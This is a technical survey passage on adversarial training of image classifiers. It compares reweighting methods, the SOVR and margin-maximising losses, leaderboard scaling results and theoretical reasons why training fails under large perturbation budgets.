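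An experiment from 2026 measures how much the attack's loss matters. Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, attacked pretrained robust networks with the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They ran it for 100 steps with different losses. The targeted attack uses a similar ratio but tries to make the network choose particular wrong classes. These are the robust accuracies for WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255:

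| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Logit ratio | Targeted logit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.3 | 68.2 | 67.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.1 | 39.6 | 38.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 37.4 | 32.5 | 31.3 |

Attacks using cross-entropy overstated robustness by three points on CIFAR-10 and by five or six on the other datasets, relative to the targeted attack. Part of that difference comes from extra computation, since the targeted attack took seven times as long on CIFAR-10. But Al-Najjar and Jelasity got almost the same result without the extra computation by starting with cross-entropy and then switching to the logit ratio. This gave 67.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 69.6% for the opposite order. They conclude that cross-entropy is useful for starting an attack and the ratio for completing it.

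The effect on GAIRAT is much larger. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured its accuracy at 54.8% under 100-step PGD. Adjusting the step size while keeping cross-entropy lowered this to 51.0%, but C&W lowered it to 39.9%. Standard training was slightly more robust to C&W than to PGD in the same tests. The choice of the attack's loss therefore explains most of GAIRAT's apparent advantage.

The SPSA results of Kanai and colleagues support this. SPSA should normally be a weaker attack than PGD, and it was weaker for standard training. But it reduced GAIRAT's accuracy to 47.4%, while PGD left it at 62.0%, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. MAIL showed the same pattern with a smaller gap.

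For MART, the gap between attacks is smaller. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses MART as a baseline for its own method, HICAT. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, MART scored 56.3% under ten-step PGD, 55.5% with 50 steps, 52.3% under C&W and 50.7% under AutoAttack. The paper also varies the number of steps from 10 to 500 for several attacks and reports a "sharp degradation" in MART's accuracy. Between 10 and 50 steps, however, the type of attack mattered more than the number of steps, since the extra PGD steps lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points and switching to C&W lowered it by another 3.2.

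MMA seems to have a different weakness. It was more robust than standard training under C&W and nearly as robust under SPSA, but its accuracy fell to 37.2% under AutoAttack. Poorly scaled logits can't explain this, because C&W would have exposed them. Kanai and colleagues found that MMA had the steepest cross-entropy loss of any method they compared, and they blame this for its failure against AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. MMA held up better against Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. The original MMA tests ran PGD many times on each image, but this does not replace testing with different types of attack.

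### High entropy as an explanation

These tests show that PGD overestimates the robustness of several methods, but they don't show why the networks are less robust. In *Entropy Weighted Adversarial Training* (EWAT), Kim, Tack and colleagues (2021) attribute the weakness to uncertain predictions. They argue that emphasising examples that are misclassified or have poor margins makes the network's internal representations of different classes overlap. More attacked images then get high-entropy predictions, and a further small change can easily flip their predicted labels. EWAT's weights are meant to counter this.

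EWAT avoided the large drops seen with GAIRAT and MAIL, but this is weak evidence for the entropy explanation. According to Kanai and colleagues, EWAT adds its weighted loss to the ordinary cross-entropy, with the extra weights averaging 1 in each batch. If A, B and C made up a batch, their total weights would be 1.71, 2.29 and 2.00. B would count only 1.3 times as much as A, so training would remain close to the standard method. EWAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also almost the same as the standard method's. It may therefore have avoided the drops by changing the weights very little, rather than by correcting high entropy.

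Entropy is also an unreliable measure of how close an image is to the decision boundary. Probabilities of (0.51, 0.49, 0.00) are almost tied and have an entropy of 0.69. Probabilities of (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) have a much larger logit margin (1.10) but also a higher entropy (0.95).

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022) conclude nearly the opposite, that models with high entropy can be better at learning robustness. Their two training methods, MER and FAIT, were more robust than TRADES under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. High entropy accompanies a lack of robustness in GAIRAT, but it doesn't seem to be enough to cause one.

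### Shrinking logit margins

Kanai and colleagues propose a different explanation, that weighting reduces the logit margins of easy examples without increasing those of hard ones. To test this, they attacked all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at the end of training and plotted a histogram of the logit margins.

With standard adversarial training, the histogram of margins had two peaks, one for easy images with large positive margins and one for hard images with margins near zero. The histograms for MART, MMA, GAIRAT and MAIL each had a single, sharper peak near zero. The easy images had lost their large margins, without the hard images moving towards larger margins as they would have if the weighting had succeeded.

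A very small weight can cause this. An easy image such as A regains weight only once it drifts close to the boundary, so training keeps it on the correct side but does little to move it much further away.

The average logit margins after the attack show how large the differences were. Both columns are for PreActResNet-18.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.66 | 7.55 |
| MART | 3.46 | 8.08 |
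| EWAT | 2.25 | 9.32 |
| GAIRAT | 0.26 | 3.91 |
| MAIL | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| MMA | −0.56 | 4.31 |

On SVHN, the two methods that beat standard training under AutoAttack, MART and EWAT, also had larger average margins than it did, though MART's average varied considerably between runs. GAIRAT, MAIL and MMA had much smaller margins and lower robust accuracy than standard training on both datasets. But a smaller average margin did not always mean lower robustness. On CIFAR-10, EWAT was as robust as standard training despite a clearly smaller average margin. Standard training on SVHN showed the two peaks halfway through training but only one at the end.

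Raw logit margins are not directly comparable between networks, so Kanai and colleagues also took account of how quickly the logits change. They call an image potentially misclassified if it fails their guarantee based on Lipschitz constants. Those constants are hard to compute for a neural network, so in practice they tested the following condition, with the slopes measured at the image itself:

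z_y − (highest wrong logit) < ε × ( steepest slope of any logit + slope of the true logit )

Doubling all the logits would double both sides and leave the result unchanged.

Most methods that emphasise hard examples had a higher share of potentially misclassified images than standard training, though EWAT was an exception in some settings. Methods with a high share on the test images also tended to have low accuracy under AutoAttack. The measure can also account for MMA, because a steep slope raises the share just as a small margin does.

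However, the share is only an estimate, and the comparison covers only a few methods, which differ in more than their margins. The comparison fits the explanation based on easy examples better than the one based on entropy, but it doesn't prove that shrinking margins cause the loss of robustness.

*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion, suggesting that earlier weighting methods do poorly under AutoAttack and C&W because they greatly reduce the influence of less vulnerable examples. Its own method balances more vulnerable and less vulnerable examples more evenly, and scored 9.6 points higher than GAIRAT under AutoAttack on WideResNet-34-10. This result supports that explanation, but GAIRAT is easy to beat under AutoAttack.

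### Weighting TRADES instead of cross-entropy

The strongest evidence in favour of weighting comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues. They applied MAIL's weights to TRADES and reached 50.6% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, 2.5 points more than TRADES alone. They also tried GAIRAT's weights and two other base losses:

| Base loss | No weights | GAIRAT's weights | MAIL's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
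| Cross-entropy | 44.9 | 36.3 | 44.1 |
| MART | 48.4 | 46.0 | 47.2 |
| TRADES | 48.1 | 44.4 | 50.6 |

(Their main comparison gives 33.4% for GAIRAT and 44.2% for MAIL with cross-entropy.) Only one of the six weighted combinations was more robust than its base loss.

With weighted cross-entropy, image A has almost no influence on training. With TRADES, MAIL weights only the KL term, so the clean cross-entropy still raises A's logit margin on the clean image.

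MAIL also uses less extreme weights with TRADES. If A, B and C made up a batch, rescaling their weights to average 1 would give 0.36, 1.10 and 1.54. The KL term helps carry the clean margin over to the altered image, and A's would keep about a third of its usual strength. MAIL with TRADES therefore avoids the problem Kanai and colleagues identified, although they didn't test this combination.

Some weighting schemes work poorly even with the clean term. GAIRAT's weights lowered the accuracy of TRADES by 3.7 points. In another test with TRADES, Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced MAIL's smooth formula with one that gives some images a weight of exactly zero. Accuracy fell from 50.6% to 43.4% under AutoAttack, but by only 1.5 points under PGD.

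The two groups also disagree about MAIL with cross-entropy. Wang, Liu and colleagues found it 0.7 points less robust than standard training, while Kanai and colleagues found it 8.4 points less robust. About three points of this discrepancy come from the later study's stronger baseline, and the rest from its lower score for MAIL.

The two groups trained ResNet-18 with different settings. Wang, Liu and colleagues used a starting learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0035 (weight decay steadily pulls the network's parameters towards zero). Kanai and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.0005, and trained longer before first cutting the learning rate.

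They also report a β of 0.5 for MAIL, where the original value was −0.5. Under MAIL's formula, this change makes the weights much less extreme, at 0.08 for A and almost exactly 1 for B and C, which should bring MAIL closer to standard training. The change in β therefore doesn't easily explain the lower score, and neither study varied these settings one at a time.

The gain from weighting TRADES also depends on the network and dataset. On WideResNet-32-10, weighting raised AutoAttack accuracy only from 53.4% to 53.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points. With ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 45.7% to 49.1% on SVHN but went from 24.9% to 24.8% on CIFAR-100.

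## Can a loss enlarge small margins without shrinking large ones?

Reweighted cross-entropy tends to lower the margins of easy images without raising those of hard ones. To avoid this, Kanai and colleagues proposed SOVR (switching one-vs-the-rest), which keeps cross-entropy for easy images and uses a different kind of loss for the images with the smallest logit margins.

### A different loss for hard images

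SOVR first attacks every image in a batch with PGD, exactly as standard adversarial training does. It then ranks the altered images by logit margin and puts the M% with the smallest margins in a hard set. The loss is

(1/N) · [ Σ over easy images of cross-entropy + λ · Σ over hard images of the one-vs-the-rest loss ]

where N is the number of images and λ is a constant. With a batch of 128 and M = 40, about 51 images get the one-vs-the-rest loss. The ranking adds almost nothing to the training time.

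For one image, the one-vs-the-rest loss is

ln(1 + exp(−z_y)) + Σ_{k≠y} ln(1 + exp(z_k))

The one-vs-the-rest loss treats the network as separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each class. Its first term is small when the true logit is far above zero, and each other term is small when the logit of its wrong class is far below zero. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves it unchanged but changes the one-vs-the-rest loss.

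The one-vs-the-rest loss is never below cross-entropy. To see why, write both in the same form:

cross-entropy = −z_y + ln( Σ_k exp(z_k) )

one-vs-the-rest = −z_y + ln( Π_k (1 + exp(z_k)) )

With two logits a and b, the product is (1 + eᵃ)(1 + eᵇ) = 1 + eᵃ + eᵇ + eᵃ⁺ᵇ, which exceeds the sum eᵃ + eᵇ by 1 + eᵃ⁺ᵇ. The product is larger than the sum for any number of classes. For random logits in ten classes, Kanai and colleagues found that the one-vs-the-rest loss was about four times as large as cross-entropy.

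The constant λ can cancel this difference. The table gives the losses for the three sample images, with B and C in the hard set and λ = 0.4, the value used for CIFAR-10. Each image's logits average zero and match the altered probabilities used earlier.

| Image | Altered logits | Cross-entropy | One-vs-the-rest | SOVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, secure | 1.66, −0.48, −1.18 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
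| B, borderline | 0.39, 0.61, −1.00 | 0.92 | 1.88 | 0.75 |
| C, misclassified | −0.40, 1.21, −0.81 | 1.90 | 2.75 | 1.10 |

B and C have smaller losses here than under standard training. A's share of the upward push on the true logits rises from 9% to 27%, whereas GAIRAT and MAIL reduce that share almost to zero. The exact figures depend on the choice of logits, but SOVR clearly doesn't have to give hard images more weight overall. The argument for SOVR depends instead on how the push changes as the margin grows.

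A simpler option would be to penalise small logit margins directly. Kanai and colleagues rejected this because the logit margin includes only the wrong class with the highest logit, and an attack might do better by raising the logit of another wrong class if that logit changes faster. Even with unlimited data, minimising the logit margin loss also doesn't guarantee the best possible classifier, whereas minimising cross-entropy or the one-vs-the-rest loss does.

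### How fast the margin grows

The theoretical argument uses a toy problem with one image and K classes. All the logits start at zero, and gradient descent moves them directly, in infinitely small steps, with no network in between. The wrong logits then stay equal to one another, so a single number, the logit margin m, describes the state. It grows at these rates:

- one-vs-the-rest: 2 / (1 + exp(m/2))
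- cross-entropy: K / (exp(m) + K − 1)

Both rates equal 1 when m = 0. Once the margin is large, the first shrinks like exp(−m/2) and the second like exp(−m), so the one-vs-the-rest loss keeps pushing for longer. Solving the two equations gives the margin at time t:

- one-vs-the-rest: m/2 + exp(m/2) = t + 1
- cross-entropy: exp(m) + (K − 1) · m = Kt + 1

For large t the exponentials dominate, so the margin grows like 2 ln t under one-vs-the-rest and like ln(Kt) under cross-entropy. Since ln(Kt) = ln K + ln t and ln K is fixed, the ratio of the first margin to the second tends to 2.

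In the toy problem, no fixed weight lets cross-entropy keep up, because multiplying the loss by w has the same effect as training w times as long, which eventually adds only ln w to the margin. A tenfold weight adds about 2.3.

The ratio approaches 2 very slowly, however. With ten classes, the equations give:

| Time t | Margin, one-vs-the-rest | Margin, cross-entropy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
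| 10 | 4.35 | 4.15 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 9.14 | 6.85 | 1.33 |
| 10,000 | 18.42 | 11.51 | 1.60 |
| 1,000,000 | 27.63 | 16.12 | 1.71 |

Kanai and colleagues then trained real networks with each loss applied to every image. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, the average margin with one-vs-the-rest was 1.87 times the margin with cross-entropy on the small network and 1.78 times on the wide one. The ratio was 1.76 on SVHN and 1.56 on CIFAR-100. They conclude that the toy problem describes real training well.

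The toy problem predicts the right direction, but the close match with 2 looks like a coincidence. Standard training on CIFAR-10 ended with an average margin of 3.66 in the main experiments. The toy problem reaches that margin at about t = 7, when the predicted ratio is still 1.0. A ratio of 1.87 would require a t of about 10¹⁴ and a one-vs-the-rest margin of about 66. Much of the measured difference must come from something the toy problem leaves out, perhaps that all images share one set of weights.

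The toy problem is more accurate about the effect of the number of classes. With K = 100, it predicts that cross-entropy will have a larger margin than one-vs-the-rest until about t = 100. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy did produce larger margins early in training before one-vs-the-rest overtook it.

### Larger margins or just larger logits?

Scaling up the logits also enlarges the logit margins, without making any image more robust. This lowers both losses on images that the network already classifies correctly, and it keeps lowering the one-vs-the-rest loss for longer. Larger margins alone are therefore not evidence that SOVR works.

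In reply, Kanai and colleagues compared the slopes of the logits, which rescaling would increase by the same factor as the margins. The slopes of the networks trained with SOVR did not differ significantly from those under standard training, and a smaller share of images counted as potentially misclassified. The margins had therefore grown relative to the slopes.

This answers the objection in principle, although that share is only an estimate. The advantage also varies between datasets. On CIFAR-10, the average training margin rose from 3.66 to 4.34 on the small network and from 6.96 to 8.56 on the wide one. The average hardly changed on CIFAR-100 (2.41 to 2.44) or SVHN (7.55 to 7.59), although robust accuracy improved on both. Kanai and colleagues consider averages a poor summary because a few images have very large margins. They rely more on the histograms, which show more images in the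 peak of large margins than standard training produces.

### SOVR under AutoAttack

TRADES already has its own term for altered images, so SOVR can't simply replace its loss. TSOVR combines the two by applying the SOVR loss to the clean images and keeping the KL term of TRADES. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for the two networks from the re-evaluation, PreActResNet-18 (small) and WideResNet-34-10 (wide).

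| Method | CIFAR-10, small | CIFAR-10, wide | SVHN, small | CIFAR-100, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.0 | 51.9 | 45.6 | 23.7 |
| SOVR | 49.4 | 53.1 | 48.5 | 24.3 |
| TRADES | 48.8 | 52.9 | 49.4 | 23.2 |
| TSOVR | 49.8 | 53.3 | 49.9 | 24.6 |

SOVR beat standard training by a statistically significant 0.6 to 2.9 points in all four settings. None of the weighting methods in the same study did this. Clean accuracy changed by less than a point. It rose from 81.6% to 81.9% on CIFAR-10 with the small network and fell from 53.0% to 52.1% on CIFAR-100.

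The gains over TRADES are smaller. SOVR beat TRADES by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 with the small network and by 0.2 with the wide one, but trailed it by 0.9 points on SVHN. TSOVR had the highest robust accuracy in every setting, but it beat TRADES by only 0.4 to 1.4 points and lost 0.2 to 2.2 points of clean accuracy.

PGD understates SOVR's robustness. On CIFAR-10 with the small network, SOVR scored 50.9% under PGD, below the 52.5% of standard training, but it beat standard training under C&W (51.5% against 50.0%) and SPSA (57.7% against 56.8%). GAIRAT shows the opposite pattern, so anyone choosing between losses by PGD alone would have picked GAIRAT and rejected SOVR.

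SOVR mostly kept its lead when Kanai and colleagues attacked the same networks with larger budgets. At 12/255, the small CIFAR-10 network scored 30.3% with SOVR and 28.6% with standard training. At 16/255, it scored 14.3% with SOVR and 13.6% with standard training. TRADES reached 16.0% at that budget, and TSOVR reached 17.0%. On SVHN at 16/255, SOVR no longer had an advantage.

### Why not use the new loss for every image?

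When Kanai and colleagues applied the one-vs-the-rest loss to more images by raising M, margins on the training images grew steadily and were largest when the loss covered all images (M = 100). However, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images also grew, and accuracy under AutoAttack was highest at M = 40. Raising λ also enlarged training margins and increased overfitting.

The growth rates in the toy problem suggest a reason. With ten classes and a margin of 6, cross-entropy barely increases the margin, at a rate of 0.024, while the one-vs-the-rest rate is 0.095, about four times as high. At a margin of 10, it is about 30 times as high. Applying the one-vs-the-rest loss to every image therefore keeps increasing the margins of training images that the network already classifies securely, and the network can achieve this by memorising details that don't carry over to new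 images. Restricting the loss to the images with the smallest margins avoids most of this.

For the small CIFAR-10 network, Kanai and colleagues tuned M and λ with a grid search. SOVR was at least comparable to standard training at every setting they tried, so the improvement doesn't depend on one choice of values.

### Margin-maximising cross-entropy

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, changed the loss for all images instead. Their main aim was to train several networks that vote together, with the largest possible margin on the worst altered image. The loss they designed for this, margin-maximising cross-entropy (MCE), also works for a single network. For a true class y and a wrong class j, it is

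CE(z, y) + CE(−z, j)

The second term negates every logit and treats the wrong class j as the correct one, so it is small when j has the lowest logit. Training averages this term over all the wrong classes, and PGD searches for the perturbation that most increases the resulting loss.

With two classes, the second term equals the first, so MCE is twice the cross-entropy. With more classes, the two terms differ. For the altered image B, cross-entropy widens the gap between the true logit and the leading wrong one at a rate of 1.10. The second term adds 0.53, partly by pushing the leading wrong logit down and the third logit up, which evens out the wrong classes. It adds 0.80 for C and 0.22 for A. Compared with cross-entropy alone, the total rate is nearly double for A and about 50% higher for B and C, so MCE also widens the gap faster on secure images.

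Unlike this formula, the paper's pseudocode divides the second term by the number of classes as well as averaging it, so with ten classes the term has a tenth of its stated weight. Anyone reproducing the results would have to check which version produced them.

Zhang and colleagues added MCE to five methods on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the network's weights during training as well as the images.

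| Method | Clean, before → after | PGD-20, before → after | AutoAttack, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.3 → 85.6 | 54.1 → 55.4 | 50.1 → 52.1 |
| TRADES | 83.3 → 84.8 | 55.0 → 56.2 | 51.9 → 52.4 |
| MART | 83.1 → 83.7 | 55.8 → 56.3 | 50.9 → 52.8 |
| GAIRAT | 83.9 → 84.6 | 59.0 → 61.8 | 44.0 → 44.2 |
| AWP | 85.3 → 85.0 | 57.4 → 58.4 | 53.7 → 54.7 |

Adding MCE improved every method under AutoAttack and increased training time by less than 5%. The two-point gain for standard training partly reflects a low baseline, since Pang and colleagues reached 52.2% on the same network without MCE. The one-point gain from adding MCE to AWP is more convincing because that baseline is stronger. GAIRAT gained 2.8 points under PGD but almost nothing under AutoAttack, so MCE doesn't fix the problems caused by extreme weights.

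On ResNet-18, where Zhang and colleagues used only PGD, MCE raised robust accuracy more at the last checkpoint than at the best one. The gains were 2.1 and 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, and 4.0 and 1.2 points on SVHN. Some of its benefit therefore comes from reducing robust overfitting, which early stopping also does.

### Adding SOVR to stronger recipes

A new loss is more useful if its gain adds to those from other improvements. Kanai and colleagues tested SOVR with AWP, with a million synthetic images from a generative model, and with self-ensemble adversarial training (SEAT), which averages the network's weights over the course of training. All results are for wide networks on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

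| Recipe | Usual loss | SOVR | TRADES | TSOVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 55.0 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 56.4 |
| SEAT | 54.9 | 55.5 | – | – |
| A million synthetic images | 59.3 | 60.9 | 60.1 | 60.9 |

SOVR added 0.6 to 1.6 points, about as much as it added to plain adversarial training. The gain with synthetic images is the least certain, because the standard runs varied by about 0.9 points. SOVR has a clearer advantage over TRADES in clean accuracy, reaching 88.1% with synthetic images compared with 86.1% for TRADES. TSOVR matched SOVR's robustness with synthetic images, but its clean accuracy was as low as that of TRADES.

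When TSOVR was combined with AWP, the best setting was M = 100, which applies the one-vs-the-rest loss to every image. This fits the overfitting explanation, because AWP itself reduces overfitting and so there is less need to spare the easy images. The result also suggests that much of the benefit comes from the shape of the loss, and that singling out hard examples matters mainly when overfitting is severe.

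### The most robust CIFAR-10 models

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests submitted models with AutoAttack and records any stronger attack that lowers their scores. Its CIFAR-10 list for perturbations up to 8/255 has 98 models, and Bunzel found none published after 2024. The top entry, a very large WideResNet-94-16 network, has a clean accuracy of 93.7% and a robust accuracy of 73.7%.

The second-place model, with 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, adds a step called MeanSparse to the same WideResNet-94-16 after training. A version of PGD adapted to that step reduces the model's accuracy to 73.1%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse.

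Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the top model with TRADES and β = 5. They also softened the labels, averaged the weights and ran ten PGD steps per update, but they didn't weight or sort images by margin. The following leaderboard entries show how results with little or no change in the loss have improved:

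| Year | Network | Synthetic images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 53.1 |
| 2021 | WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 60.7 |
| 2021 | WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million | 63.4 |
| 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 67.3 |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 70.7 |
| 2024 | WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million | 71.6 |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 73.7 |

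The first and last rows both use TRADES but differ by 20.6 points. The quality of the synthetic images seems to matter as well as their number. On the same network, 20 million images from a newer generator gave better results than 100 million from an older one, though other training settings also changed. The last two rows use the same number of images, and the larger network is 2.1 points more robust.

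Changing the loss makes a much smaller difference on the same leaderboard. A revised KL term scored 67.7% with the same network and amount of data that gave 67.3% in 2023. Among older entries that used WideResNet-28-10 and extra images, MART scored 56.3%, GAIRAT 59.6%, and a method with a TRADES-style loss 59.5%. Under PGD, MART had scored 1.9 points higher than the TRADES-style method.

Bartoldson and colleagues also measured how robustness depends on scale. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the adversarial loss with

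A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and the other symbols are fitted constants (this β is not the TRADES weight). B and E depend on image quality, and E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. With good synthetic images, the best way to use ten times the computation was to make the network about 3.6 times as large and the dataset about 2.7 times as large. With the poorest images, more of the extra computation should go to the network.

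The fitted curve levels off near 90% robust accuracy, partly because some attacks within the budget change what the picture appears to show. In a small study, people agreed with the original label on only about 90% of the attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching 90% robust accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while training their best model took a little over 10²¹. They conclude that further progress needs more efficient training methods and better architectures as well as scale.

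A better loss could be one such method, but SOVR was tested with at most a million synthetic images. The tests don't show whether its gain of about one point would hold with 300 million, where overfitting is presumably a smaller problem.

The highest robust accuracy reported since then also came from a change other than a margin-based loss. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaced the last layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' model with one that assigns each image to the nearest class prototype. Robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The prototypes depend partly on the network's predictions for the other images in the batch, which makes the gradients misleading for ordinary attacks. Wang therefore used Square Attack and attacked smoother substitutes for the model. The 76.4% is not directly comparable with the leaderboard's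 73.7% because the attacks differed.

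## Why does training fail when the perturbation budget is large?

Nearly all the results so far come from networks trained with a budget of 8/255. With larger budgets, standard adversarial training can fail completely. Ding and colleagues trained a network with a fixed budget of 24/255, and its accuracy was little better than chance.

Training with a large perturbation budget can fail for three reasons. There may be no classifier that withstands perturbations of that size. A robust classifier may exist, but gradient descent doesn't find it. Or the attack used in training may be too weak to find the worst perturbations, in which case training seems to succeed until someone tests the classifier with a stronger attack.

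### When no robust classifier exists

If an attacker can turn two images of different classes into the same picture, no classifier can classify both correctly under attack. With a per-pixel budget of ε, this is possible when the images differ by at most 2ε at every pixel, because the attacker can move each one halfway toward the other.

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can make every image identical by turning all its pixels mid-grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) makes this point about MNIST. For CIFAR-10 the same limit is about 128/255, far above the budgets at which training fails.

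Shaeiri and colleagues also calculated the limit for two simple kinds of data. In the first, each of two classes is a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ, the centres are a distance D apart, and the budget limits the Euclidean length of the alteration. The lowest possible error under attack is then

Φ( (2ε − D) / 2σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With D = 4 and σ = 1, the error is 2.3% without an attack, 15.9% at ε = 1 and 50% at ε = 2. Robustness declines gradually and runs out at half the distance between the centres.

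When every pixel is either black (0) or white (1) and the budget limits the change to each pixel, any budget below 0.5 is harmless, because rounding each pixel restores the original image. At 0.5, the error jumps to one half. MNIST digits are mostly black and white, which suggests that a classifier could in principle be robust at budgets close to 0.5.

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) reports the average Euclidean distance from a CIFAR-10 image to the nearest image of another class. With pixel values between 0 and 1, this average ranges from 8.2 to 10.9 across the ten classes. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by ε moves it a distance of ε√3072, so two images can conflict only if they are at most twice that distance apart, which is 7.0 at ε = 16/255. Most images are therefore unlikely to have a conflict at that budget,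 although some pairs may be closer than the averages suggest. At 24/255 the limit is 10.4, so distances alone no longer rule out conflicts. But images near that limit would conflict only if they differed by almost the maximum amount in nearly every pixel value.

The absence of conflicts shows only that some classifier could handle these particular images. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) gives a lower bound of zero for the loss on CIFAR-10 at Euclidean budgets of 1.0 and 2.0. When the researchers trained ResNet-18 at 1.0, the training loss fell to zero, but the test loss stayed around 1 and robust accuracy was just above 50%. The network was robust on the training images but generalised poorly to new ones.

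It is much harder to find out whether any classifier would also be robust on new images. Shaeiri and colleagues proved that finding the best robust classifier is NP-hard in general, even for someone who knows the data distribution exactly, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist.

### Linear models with separable data

Theory gives conditions under which training succeeds for linear models. In *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) consider two classes that a linear classifier can separate. Let γ be the largest margin, the distance from the best boundary to the nearest training example, and let ε be the maximum Euclidean length of an alteration. If ε is smaller than γ, the best classifier still separates all the altered examples, with a margin of at least γ − ε.

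Under this condition, they prove that gradient descent on the altered examples reduces the adversarial loss roughly in proportion to ln(t)²/t after t steps. The classifier reaches a margin of ε in a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − ε), whereas gradient descent on the original examples can need exponentially many steps to reach the same margin.

The guarantee weakens as ε approaches γ. In the simplest case, the algorithm updates the weights only for examples with margins of at most ε. If every input has length at most 1, it needs at most ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))² updates. With γ = 1, the bound is 9 updates at ε = 0.5, 361 at ε = 0.9 and about 39,600 at ε = 0.99. Charles and colleagues do not resolve what happens when the data are not separable.

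Training can also be erratic below the limit. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) proves that, for linear classifiers trained with a per-pixel budget and any constant step size, the weights eventually point in the direction with the largest robust margin. It also proves that no single rate of convergence holds for all datasets. For any sufficiently large number of steps T, there is a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a fixed constant, whatever the step size.

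That dataset has a single example, with one large coordinate and a huge number of tiny ones that the attacker can overwrite. The weights on the tiny coordinates should be zero, but each update overshoots, so they keep oscillating around zero. The attacker exploits all these weights at once, and the combined effect outweighs the progress on the large coordinate. The loss keeps rising at some steps however long training continues, whereas in ordinary training it eventually falls steadily. The construction needs 16T⁴ tiny coordinates, or 1.6 billion for T = 100, so it is weak evidence about images with 3,072 values.

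In *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) studies least-squares regression under Euclidean attacks and finds that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best weights. In ordinary least squares without noise, a constant learning rate can guarantee this.

### When ignoring the input is optimal

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that when the perturbation budget ε is large enough, setting all the weights of a linear classifier to zero minimises the adversarial loss. The result is a constant classifier, which gives the same answer for every image.

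A short argument shows why. If ε is at least as large as every entry of the image, the attacker can set the whole input to zero. A linear model without a constant term then gives all K classes the same probability, so its loss is ln K. No weights can guarantee a lower loss than this, and zero weights achieve it. (The threshold in the paper's own proof depends on the weights. With three or more classes, it can grow without limit as they shrink, so it doesn't give one threshold for all weights.)

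Their smallest example has one weight, θ, and one input, x = 1. The loss is ln(1 + exp(θx)), which falls as θ becomes more negative. The attacker lowers x by ε when θ is negative and raises it by ε when θ is positive, so the worst-case loss is

ln( 1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|) )

At θ = 0, the slope of this loss is (1 − ε)/2 on the left and (1 + ε)/2 on the right.

| ε | Slope left of zero | Slope right of zero | Loss at θ = 0 | Loss at θ = −2 |
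|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

With ε = 0.6, both slopes are positive, so gradient descent decreases θ and the loss falls towards zero. With ε = 1.2, the loss rises on both sides of θ = 0, so θ gets stuck there. No optimiser could avoid this, because an attacker with a budget above 1 can reverse the sign of the input and defeat any θ. At ε = 0.99, just below the limit, training still works but starts very slowly because the left slope is only 0.005.

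Adding a second input, x = 0.5, shows that training can fail even when some robustness is achievable. With ε = 0.8, any negative θ classifies the first input correctly under every permitted attack, but no θ can do this for the second. The left slopes are 0.10 for the first input and −0.15 for the second. Their average is −0.025, so θ = 0 minimises the average loss, and the second input prevents the model from learning a negative θ that would protect the first.

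### Why the gradient jumps

Liu and colleagues' theorem about constant classifiers requires the loss to be convex, so it doesn't apply to neural networks. But networks can have kinks like the one at θ = 0, where the worst input switches from 1 − ε to 1 + ε as θ increases. The loss is continuous there, but its slope jumps by ε. In a network, this can happen when two very different alterations of an image are equally harmful. A tiny change in the weights can then make either one the worst, which abruptly changes the gradient.

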